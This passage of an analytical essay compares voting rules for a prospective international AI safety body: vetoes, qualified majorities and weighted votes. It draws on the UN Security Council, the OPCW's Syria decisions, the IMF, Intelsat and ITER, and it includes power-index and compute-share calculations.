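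The Council resolution behind the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a second case, with a cleverer design. It reversed the usual default, so that if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September despite Russian and Chinese opposition.

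The Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, but members never approved them, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the panel for one year, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports. Both permanent members hold that the snapback was illegal and regard the sanctions as void, though the sanctions remain in force on paper.

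In each case, other states could still collect evidence, and a group of them later set up a team outside the UN to monitor North Korea. The General Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, but it cannot override the veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president as saying that such debates are no substitute for Council action.

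The expiry date of an AI inspectorate may matter as much as the rule for creating it. Governments like expiry dates because they make it possible to drop a body that works badly, and few would accept permanent inspectors for a technology that changes every few months. A treaty could still let governments end the inspectorate by having it continue unless a majority votes against it, or by making renewal a procedural decision. Its budget and appointments would also need protection from vetoes, since the Iran panel's members were never appointed even while its mandate was in force.

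### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an exception to the veto for atomic energy. In March, an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had suggested that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and operate every dangerous atomic plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman to present the plan, added penalties for violations. He told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

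Baruch proposed removing the veto only for punishing violations of the atomic agreement. He argued that a permanent member caught building a bomb could otherwise veto its own punishment, leaving states that kept the agreement with no protection against it. The United States, then the only state with atomic weapons, offered to stop making them and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working. Baruch said that a country giving up such a weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

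Acheson thought the clause was useless because punishing a great power meant war, and a UN vote would not determine whether other states would fight. His committee had relied on warning instead. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would know and have time to respond before it had bombs.

The Soviet Union had three main objections:

- **The veto.** Moscow held that agreement among the great powers was the foundation of the UN. Most members voted with Washington at the time, so "no veto" meant that an American-led majority would judge Soviet conduct.
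- **The order of steps.** The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Under Baruch's stages, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the Americans still had bombs.
- **Ownership.** An authority that owned mines and plants would control part of the Soviet economy.

In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to inspectors' daily work once the Security Council had set up a control system, but he insisted on keeping it for punishing violations. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it had gone no further when the Soviet Union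 tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much the clause mattered. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Baruch's language on punishment was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more weight on Washington's wish to keep its monopoly. Barton Bernstein, in a 1974 article on the negotiations, argued that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, suggests that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

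Holloway's evidence is strong. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and removing the veto clause would not have settled the disputes over timing and ownership. The clause probably made refusal easier to defend in public but did not cause it. Molotov's concession may be more useful to designers today because it separates two powers that Baruch had tied together. A rival that will never let a majority punish it may still let inspectors make day-to-day decisions without its consent.

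### The argument for reserved vetoes

The usual defence of the Security Council's rule has three premises:

1. Great powers will not join a security body that can act against them.
2. Nobody can enforce a decision against a great power that resists.
3. A body that tried would therefore risk a larger war than the one it hoped to stop.

The record of 1945 fairly clearly shows that the sponsoring powers made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. They said that they could not be expected to take on duties under "a decision in which they had not concurred". When smaller states resisted, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. Some of this was bargaining, and because the smaller states gave way, nobody found out whether the powers would really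 have stayed out. The veto was not the only concession, since Forethought attributes the supermajority requirement to everyone else's insistence.

A veto does not guarantee that a great power will join. The United States stayed out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, even though it would have had a veto on the League's Council. Great powers also do not always demand a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical-weapons treaty, whose executive council can decide by a two-thirds vote. The argument that great powers need a veto to join is strongest for bodies that can order the use of force.

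**On enforcement**, the premise holds for military action against a nuclear power but is much weaker for reports and inspections. The North Korea panel could not punish anyone, yet Russia considered its reports damaging enough to justify a lone veto. The Security Council's veto also covers far more than this premise can justify, including the admission of new members and sanctions on third countries. The Charter itself limits the veto in some cases by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Security Council Report suggests reviving that duty as one way to restrain the veto.

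There is little evidence that the veto has prevented war between the permanent members. They have not fought a general war with one another since 1945, but nuclear deterrence alone could explain that. The closest test came in June 1950, when the Security Council backed the defence of South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting it and so could not veto the decision. Soviet pilots later secretly fought American pilots over Korea. The conflict did not become a world war, but it shows how a Council decision can lead one great power's forces to fight another's.

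A veto also doesn't stop a permanent member from starting a war. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion the next day. The third premise supports, at most, a veto over the use of force and severe penalties.

### A body with two vetoes

Suppose an AI safety body has fifteen members and copies the UN Security Council's voting rule, except that only the United States and China hold vetoes. Russia is a member without a veto. In the table, each power is assumed to block measures that would seriously restrain it and abstain on those it merely dislikes.

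| Proposal | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Put a dangerous incident on the agenda | Passes with any nine votes, if the treaty classes it as procedure |
| Adopt common methods for testing models | Passes, unless a method would expose secrets of one power |
| Limit model releases by developers in other countries | Can pass if both powers and seven other members want it |
| Limit releases by American and Chinese developers alike | Fails until both powers accept it |
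| Investigate a laboratory in a third country | Depends on whether either power protects that country |
| Investigate an American or Chinese laboratory | Fails if it needs a fresh vote; can go ahead if the treaty gives inspectors standing authority |
| Renew the inspectors' mandate after a damaging report | Fails |
| Penalise the United States or China | Fails |

The main gain over consensus is that thirteen members lose the power to block decisions. Russia could no longer delay an agenda, and a small state could no longer demand a favour in return for not objecting. At the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, this rule would have removed Russia's veto, but the binding mandate would still have needed the United States to abstain.

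The other thirteen members should worry about the case in the third row, where two powers that agree with each other could seek rules for everyone else and veto any rule for themselves. The nine-vote threshold offers some protection because the pair would need seven more votes, but they could offer access to chips or models in return. Other governments might reasonably refuse to join unless any limit applied to all members equally.

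Russia, Britain and France would also be giving up a status they have at the UN. Their absence would weaken the body less than that of the United States or China, where most of the computing power for advanced AI is located. That could change, and the two vetoes would be hard to remove. Britain and France still hold UN vetoes, which neither has used since 1989, because every permanent member must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter. An AI treaty could instead give the vetoes a fixed term, but the United States and China would then have to accept that their vetoes might end while the body still had power over them.

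## Qualified majorities: outvoting a rival

Under a qualified majority, most often two thirds, no member can block a decision alone, and a bare majority cannot force one through. The treaty banning chemical weapons uses this rule. Its members, who make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), have outvoted Russia on a matter it had already vetoed in the UN Security Council. The two votes concerned the same war and nearly the same proposal, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of the two rules.

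### How the votes are counted

The OPCW's two decision-making organs count votes differently. The Conference includes every member, 193 of them in 2018. Its decisions on substance need two thirds of the members "present and voting", and a member that abstains counts as not voting, so a proposal passes if at least twice as many members vote for it as against it.

The Executive Council has 41 elected members and needs the votes of two thirds of them, or 28, however many attend. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 the Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to demand that Syria declare the chemical weapons it still held. The demand would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained. The same split would have passed easily in the Conference, where abstentions don't count.

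Opponents can also block a decision by staying away if their absence leaves the meeting without a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. Some treaties also specify who may cast a vote. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) found that agreements typically give each state one vote, some require an accredited representative in the room, and a few bar a representative from voting for more than one state. A small government that cannot afford a delegation may therefore lose its vote.

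A deadline can also help prevent deadlock. Under the chemical-weapons treaty, the Conference should first seek consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, the chair must defer the vote for 24 hours and try to broker a deal, and then the members vote. This stops an opponent from arguing indefinitely that the talks need more time. If members disagree about whether a question is procedural, they must treat it as substantive unless two thirds decide otherwise. This rule protects the minority without giving any single state the double veto that the great powers claimed in the Security Council.

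### The Syria inquiry moves to The Hague

OPCW investigators in Syria could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN-OPCW inquiry to identify the attackers. It blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for others. Russia first vetoed a renewal of the inquiry on 24 October 2017. Two days later the inquiry blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russian vetoes in November ended it. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, links the inquiry's end to that finding.

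Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW. Any member can ask for a special session of the Conference, which takes place if a third of the members agree. More than 64 countries backed the request (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). Russia tried to keep the subject off the agenda but lost the vote by 98 to 9 (OPCW, *Report of the Fourth Special Session*, 2018).

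Russia's partners proposed five amendments to the British text, none of which won more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of Burundi's, and Burundi withdrew that draft after the British text passed on 27 June 2018. Opposition to the British text extended beyond the Russian bloc. India voted against all five amendments and then against the British text.

The vote was 82 to 24, and SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms control, reports that 26 members abstained. With 82 votes in favour, opponents needed 42 to block the decision, so 18 of the abstainers would have had to vote no.

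The members outvoted Syria and Russia at least twice more. In April 2021, after Syria ignored the Council's demand, they suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. In November 2023 they recommended controls on chemicals and equipment going to Syria.

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast for or against | Share if abstentions counted |
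|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name perpetrators, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |
| Controls on supplies, November 2023 | 69 | 10 | 45 | 87% | 56% |

All three decisions would have failed if the treaty had required two thirds of all participants, including abstainers. Some abstainers might have voted yes under that rule, so the last column is only a rough guide. But many governments preferred not to take sides between Russia and the West, and the "present and voting" rule let them abstain without protecting Syria. Governments that trade with both the United States and China would probably want the same option in a vote on AI.

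The same members made less progress when they worked by consensus. In November 2018 the annual Conference voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget that included money for the new investigators. A review conference that opened the same week sought consensus on a final document and failed. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Syria opposed any mention of the joint inquiry's findings.

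### Whether the majority had the power

Russia, which was outvoted, said that assigning blame "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW" (AOL, *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure*, 2018). In *Explanation of Vote*, Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), called the decision politicised and said that nothing in the convention supported it.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame to a state, and that the OPCW's members were in effect amending the treaty. Either argument, if accepted, would have given Russia a veto, because it has one in the Security Council and any single member can defeat a treaty amendment by voting against it at the amendment conference.

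The majority relied on the convention's general clauses. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites the Conference's power to decide on "any questions, matters or issues" related to the convention and its duty to oversee compliance. It requires the staff to identify perpetrators by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons, wording close to that of ordinary verification work. The reports go to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and the decision attaches no penalty to them.

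The majority has the better reading of the treaty, because a body charged with checking compliance can hardly avoid asking who broke the rules, and the investigators' findings bind nobody. Still, Russia had a point about the process, because the states that wanted the new power also decided whether the treaty already contained it. That November, Russia and China proposed a group of experts to examine the question, and the members rejected the idea by 82 votes to 30. A government considering whether to join an AI body under majority voting might accept the powers listed in the treaty and still worry that two thirds of the members could later decide it contains others. The power to name those responsible for an incident is an obvious one to include in the founding text, before anyone knows whom it will embarrass.

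The decision was also narrower than it looked, because it gave the staff standing authority to name perpetrators only in Syria. Elsewhere, the staff can help identify culprits only if the state where the attack happened asks. The text condemns the March 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, and notes that Britain had identified the agent as a Novichok, a type that Soviet scientists developed. It does not mention Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack. The members had outvoted Russia over the conduct of its ally Syria, which is easier than acting against Russia itself.

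### What the investigators found, and what changed in Syria

The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to identify the perpetrators. The 2018 decision had listed four attacks whose perpetrators were still unknown, three at Ltamenah in March 2017 and one at Saraqib in February 2018. In reports published in 2020 and 2021, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out all four, two with sarin and two with chlorine. In January 2023 it also attributed to the Syrian air force the chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. A year later it blamed Islamic State for a mustard-gas attack at Marea in 2015.

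Syria refused to recognise the team or let it in, so the investigators worked from interviews, samples, satellite images, munition remnants, and wind and flight records. Outvoting Syria had given them a mandate, a budget and staff, but no access to the sites. They could investigate without access because the victims and much of the physical evidence were outside the government's control.

The votes seem to have changed little about the weapons. Syria didn't correct its declaration after the Council demanded it in 2020, or after losing its right to vote in 2021. Reports of chemical attacks largely stopped after mid-2019, but it's hard to credit the OPCW's new mandate with much of the decline. The team hadn't yet published anything by then, the government had recaptured most of the towns where it had used gas, and the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian chemical sites in April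 2018.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and in 2025 the new authorities let OPCW inspectors visit suspected sites and promised to help destroy any remaining chemical weapons. By then the team's findings were on record, and the 2018 decision had also ordered the staff to preserve evidence for a UN body that prepares criminal cases.

Russia stayed in the convention after the 2018 vote, although its envoy said that the OPCW's future was in question, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018). It also stayed after losing its seat on the Executive Council in a 2023 election. Membership gives Russia inspection rights and a say in The Hague, and the votes had not taken away any weapons or money worth leaving over.

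### Dubai, 2012: a majority for a treaty

In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how countries exchange international calls and data. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new text to give governments a larger role in running the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted the treaty not to cover the internet.

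The agency's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised to proceed by consensus. On the second-to-last night, the chair asked delegates to raise their nameplates so he could gauge the "temperature of the room" on a resolution about the internet, and then treated the resolution as adopted. When several delegations asked whether they had just voted, the chair said they had not.

The next day Iran called for a formal vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services. The sentence passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign the treaty, and others soon followed. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference. The 55 that did not included the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of the EU.

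A higher threshold would not have prevented this. The agency's rules required only a simple majority, but the vote of 77 to 33 was a 70% majority and would also have met a two-thirds rule. The majority in Dubai was writing new obligations, which each state could still decline by not signing, whereas the OPCW majority was instructing staff under a treaty that Russia had already ratified and needed nothing further from Russia.

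As a result, the new regulations took effect in 2015 only among the states that accepted them, while the others stayed under the 1988 text. Members have since reviewed the regulations repeatedly without agreeing on whether to revise them again. The majority won the vote and put its view of the internet on record, but members no longer shared a single treaty, which the majority had come to update.

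Some delegates saw the votes as a breach of faith, and the treaty may have lost a few signatures as a result. However, procedure does not explain the whole split.

 The United States had said for months before the conference that it would not accept a treaty covering the internet.

### WAICO's two-thirds rule

China's new World AI Cooperation Organization has a rule much like the OPCW's. According to Magliveras, Article 7 of its founding agreement sets the quorum at two thirds of all members. The Council, on which every member sits, decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The article as he describes it has no deadline like the OPCW's 24 hours, so an opponent could argue that not every effort had been exhausted. The Council's rules of procedure, which it has yet to adopt, could settle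 who decides whether that condition has been met.

Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would carry a decision among the 29 original signatories. The correct figure is 14 if only the quorum attends and everyone votes, because the quorum is 20 (two thirds of 29, rounded up) and two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. Abstentions lower the number of votes needed. The table follows the usual practice of counting abstainers towards the quorum but not as voting.

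| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if half of the quorum abstains | Votes against that block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 13 |

With 38 members, nine could carry a decision if another thirteen attended and abstained. Thirteen members could also block any decision by staying away, because the remaining 25 would fall short of the quorum of 26.

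The top row matters because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that one member could then decide alone, but this could happen only if every other member who attends abstains. The more likely problem is that any two of the first three members could outvote the third on matters that will shape the organisation for years, such as the rules of procedure, the scale of contributions and the admission of new members. This gives other signatories a good reason to ratify early.

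Nine of the 38 founding members signed after the July ceremony. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight of them, including Iran, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania. Ratification has been slower. The Russian government accepted the agreement in November, shortly after China approved it. Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry was to notify China. Counting those two, the agreement would need one more ratification to take effect.

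China did not reserve a veto for itself, although it proposed the organisation and hosts it. It probably expects to be in the majority, as the United States did when it argued against the veto on atomic energy in 1946. Most founding members are African and Asian states that want access to AI technology, which China can supply. If the United States joined, it would expect to be in the minority. As the 39th member, it would need thirteen others to vote with it to block a decision when everyone voted. If the Council did adopt a binding rule, an outvoted member could leave, but only after giving at least a year's notice.

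### What a majority can do without the loser's help

The OPCW's experience suggests that what a majority can achieve by outvoting a state depends on what it still needs from that state. Appointing investigators, setting an agenda and publishing a report require very little cooperation. An AI body could vote to examine a serious incident over American or Chinese objections, and its staff could interview victims and study the affected computers. They could also test any model whose weights are available to download. A model that runs only on its developer's servers would be harder to test, because the developer could cut off their access. Training runs inside a company's data centre would be harder still to investigate, because the company would hold all the relevant records.

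An international body can outvote a member without endangering its budget if that member contributes little. Russia's share of the OPCW's budget was roughly 2 or 3% when members voted to fund the new team. If an AI body copied the UN's current scale of contributions, the United States would owe 22% and China about 20%, and either could seriously damage the body's finances by withholding its payment. To investigate its largest contributors, the body would need reserves or another source of money.

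Suspending a member's rights also requires nothing from that member, but it is weak pressure. Syria kept its undeclared weapons after losing its right to vote, and it was already being outvoted before then.

A limit on a rival's own conduct is different, because only the rival can carry it out. Syria did not open its stocks when the OPCW's members told it to, and the governments outvoted in Dubai never took on the new obligations. Syria was a fairly weak state with one powerful protector. If a majority ordered the United States or China to stop training a model, that government would have far more to lose than Syria did by obeying, and much less reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

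The chemical-weapons treaty allows inspections on a member's own territory without a new majority vote. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the whole Executive Council, 31 of its 41 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. The inspected state agreed to this when it joined and has no veto, but it can negotiate over how much the inspectors see once they arrive. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for such an inspection.

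## Weighted votes and majorities counted in separate groups

When every member has one vote, a state with no AI industry has as much voting power as the United States. Weighted voting instead allocates votes by some measure, most often money. In a count of 266 international organisations that Forethought reproduces, about a fifth use weighted voting, mostly development banks and bodies that manage trade in a commodity.

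The unwritten veto that state E held in the five-state example follows from a simple formula. Suppose a decision needs *q*% of all votes and one member holds *w*%. The other members hold 100 − *w*, so the decision fails without that member if 100 − *w* is less than *q*. A member therefore has a veto when

*w* > 100 − *q*.

A member needs more than 33% of the votes to veto a decision when the threshold is 67%, and more than 15% when it is 85%. A member with exactly 15% cannot block a decision at the 85% threshold, because the other members' 85% is enough to pass it. A member whose own share reaches the threshold can also pass a decision alone.

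### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has 191 members. Each member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it pays in, but every member also gets the same small number of additional votes. In 2026 the United States held 17.42% of quotas and 16.49% of votes, according to the Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

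According to an IMF list of special majorities, the Fund needs 85% of votes to amend its founding articles or expel a member, and 70% to suspend a member's voting rights. The United States can block any decision that needs 85% on its own, but to block one that needs 70% it would need allies with about another 13.5% of votes. No other country can block either kind of decision alone, but a few can do so together. In January 2016, Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands held 15.3% of votes between them, enough to block a decision that needs 85%.

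In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double quotas, move some voting power to emerging economies such as China, and elect the whole executive board. The board reform needed approval from three fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, and the quota increase could not start without it. By April 2015 most members had approved, but the Congressional Research Service (2015) described American approval as essential and still missing. Congress had to authorise it first, and did so that December. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, just over five years after the deal.

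The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* shows that members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the amendment by then. Without the United States, the figure would have been 77.30%.

The American government had negotiated and supported this reform. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* points out that the reform also left the American veto in place. So the delay did not come from a great power protecting its position from a hostile majority. When a state holds a veto, any legislature whose consent that state needs can also block a decision by failing to act.

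It happened again after December 2023, when members with 92.86% of the votes backed a further 50% increase in quotas (IMF 2023). The American governor must have voted yes, since the other governors together hold only about 83.5%. But Lawder reports that a US spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out. In May the IMF's board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)).

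### Votes and power in an invented AI body

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting the cases in which a member's vote is decisive:

1. List every possible group of members that might vote yes.
2. For each group that is large enough to pass a decision, find the members whose departure would make it fail. Those members are decisive.
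3. Count how often each member is decisive, and divide by the total for all members.

In a hypothetical AI body with eight members and invented voting weights, the United States holds 50 of the 100 votes. At a threshold of 67, nothing passes without the United States, because the other seven members hold only 50 votes. The United States needs 17 more votes. The other seven can form 128 groups (counting the empty one), of which 92 hold at least 17 votes, so the United States is decisive 92 times. China is decisive 36 times, and the counts for all eight members total 182. The American share of power is 92 divided by 182, or 51%.

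| Member | Votes | Power at a threshold of 51 | Power at 67 | Power at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 95% | 51% | 27% |
| China | 20 | 0.7% | 20% | 27% |
| European Union | 10 | 0.7% | 12% | 18% |
| Britain | 5 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Japan | 5 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| South Korea | 4 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| India | 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| A Gulf state | 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
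| Share of all 256 possible line-ups that pass | | 50% | 36% | 13% |

With a threshold of 51 votes, the United States can pass a proposal with any one other member, so China's 20 votes give it no more power than India's three. When the threshold is 85, China has as much power as the United States with well under half as many votes, because each can veto any proposal.

The United States can block every decision at all three thresholds. Its share of power falls as the threshold rises because it has a harder time passing proposals and other members gain the ability to block them. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Leech showing the same pattern at the IMF, where American power is much greater than the American share of votes but drops steeply as the threshold rises. Leech's work also shows that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's capacity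 to act.

The index treats every line-up as equally likely, which is a large weakness when members are rivals. Suppose China opposes whatever the United States proposes. With a threshold of 85 votes, nothing would pass, because the other seven members hold only 80. With a threshold of 67, the United States could still win, but it would need 17 of the 30 votes held by the remaining six members, and 25 of the 28 groups that could supply those votes include the EU. A threshold of 67 would therefore give the United States and the EU a way to bind China by vote, and China would know this when deciding whether to join.

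### What real shares of computing power would do

Computing power is the obvious basis for weighting votes in an AI body, because it tracks who can build the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

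With those weights, the United States could pass any decision alone at a threshold of 67. At a threshold of 85, it would need 13 more votes, which it could get without China if most of the others agreed. China would have a veto only if the threshold rose above 90.

Whether China would have a veto depends heavily on how its share is measured. The UN Panel's figure for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers gives China 15%, just short of a veto if decisions need 85% of the vote. The Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, counting every chip equally regardless of speed. That share would give China a veto. A simple chip count would be a strange basis for a treaty, but governments would certainly argue about it.

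The table compares several measures, with every country a member where the measure covers the world.

| Votes follow | US share | China's share | At a threshold of 67 | At a threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 20% | US has a veto | Both have vetoes |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | US decides alone | US has a veto |
| 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 75% | 15% | US decides alone | US has a veto; China just misses one |
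| UN budget contributions | 22% | About 20% | No vetoes | Both have vetoes |
| Population | About 4% | About 17% | No vetoes | China and India have vetoes |

### Problems with each measure

Computing power is hard to assign to a country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they keep some of it abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent it from another country. Ownership doesn't show this either, since most leading developers don't own the chips they use (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*). If an American company builds a data centre in the Gulf and rents it to a Korean developer, three governments could claim the votes based on its computing power.

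A country's standing can change a great deal depending on whether a rule counts the companies headquartered there or the activity on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, it links companies to one position and activity on its territory to four. Counting territory would also encourage governments to host foreign companies' data centres to gain votes.

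If votes were weighted by computing power, China could claim votes for smuggled chips only by admitting to having them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that such chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025, though the range is wide, from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million standard Nvidia chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites another estimate of over 450,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as a lower bound because so little about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

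If a body weighted votes by computing power, each side would want proof of the other's total. The members would therefore have to agree on data centre inspections before their first vote, even though arranging inspections would be one of the body's purposes.

Any count of computing power would also go out of date quickly. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that new capacity is doubling at that rate. If old chips stay in use, about 60% of all capacity at any moment is less than a year old. Countries' shares change more slowly than totals because most countries are growing at once, but the United States still went from 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 as a whole to 78% of that acquired in the first half of 2026.

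The measure's worst feature is that it would reward states with votes for building the data centres that make large training runs possible, even though the body might have to limit those runs. A state that accepted a limit could lose votes by complying.

Money is much easier to count, because a treaty can set a scale and an accountant can check who has paid. The IMF's quota formula, which guides the bargaining over quotas, gives 50% of its weight to the size of a member's economy, 30% to openness, 15% to economic variability and 5% to reserves, with an adjustment that narrows the gaps between members' shares (IMF). But scales tend to stay in place after members' economies have changed. *Optimising the decision threshold* cites a 2003 study by Rapkin and Strand that found Japan, South Korea and China significantly under-represented at the IMF. Any change to quotas needs 85% of the votes, so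 the state with the veto has to agree to it.

An AI inspectorate would cost little compared with what the large AI companies spend. If members could gain votes by paying more, either the United States or China could therefore buy a majority unless the treaty capped each member's share.

Population is the hardest of the three to fake and the slowest to change, but it has almost nothing to do with who can build dangerous models. If votes were weighted by population, the United States would have 4% of them, and China and India, its rivals for influence, would each have about four times as many. In that respect, the United States would be worse off than in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. Population works better as a second test alongside a count of states, which is how the EU uses it.

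### Intelsat: one veto and a deadline

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, is the closest precedent for a body in which one state holds most of the technology. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but gave up some control because it wanted the prestige of an international organisation.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The governing committee tried first for unanimity and otherwise decided by a majority of votes cast, which the United States could supply alone. For fourteen important matters, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, supporters needed at least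 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, so in practice a decision needed the United States and other members with at least 12.5 votes between them.

Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States needed the support of at least one European member to reach the required margin of 12.5. But if the committee had not settled certain early decisions within sixty days, the margin for those decisions fell to 8.5, and the United States could go ahead with only those three partners. The same three were enough for a quorum, so Europe could not stop a meeting by staying away.

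The lower margin applied only to decisions needed to get the first satellites working, such as their type, budget categories, contracts and launches. The Europeans could bargain over these for two months but could not delay them any longer. The margin stayed at 12.5 for everything else on the list of fourteen.

New members diluted existing members' votes, but the interim agreement limited the combined original quotas of later entrants to 17%, so the United States would always keep at least 50.6% of the votes. In 1973 a permanent agreement replaced the interim one and capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system.

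The falling margin helps prevent deadlock, and an AI body could copy it for urgent decisions, such as how to respond to a model already causing harm. It would not remove a veto held by the largest member. Intelsat is also no evidence that a rival would accept such a rule, because the Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

### ITER: rivals inside, vetoes kept

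ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has rivals among its members, which are the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Votes are weighted by contribution, so the EU has about 45% and each of the others about 9%. The EU needs one partner for a simple majority, and the other six can outvote it if they all agree.

However, weighted votes do not cover the most important decisions. Forethought lists the budget, the choice of director-general, changes to cost-sharing, new members and amendments among the matters that require unanimity. The United States, China and Russia have accepted small voting weights in a joint project, but each kept a veto over the project's budget and leadership. They also all wanted the machine they were building, and the project did not require any of them to stop doing anything at home.

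### Why states with little weight object

In the hypothetical body with a threshold of 67, India's vote is decisive in four of the 128 ways the other seven members could vote. With real computing shares, it would be decisive in none. A government whose vote is never decisive gains nothing from having it, and could be bound by rules that the largest developer wrote for everybody else.

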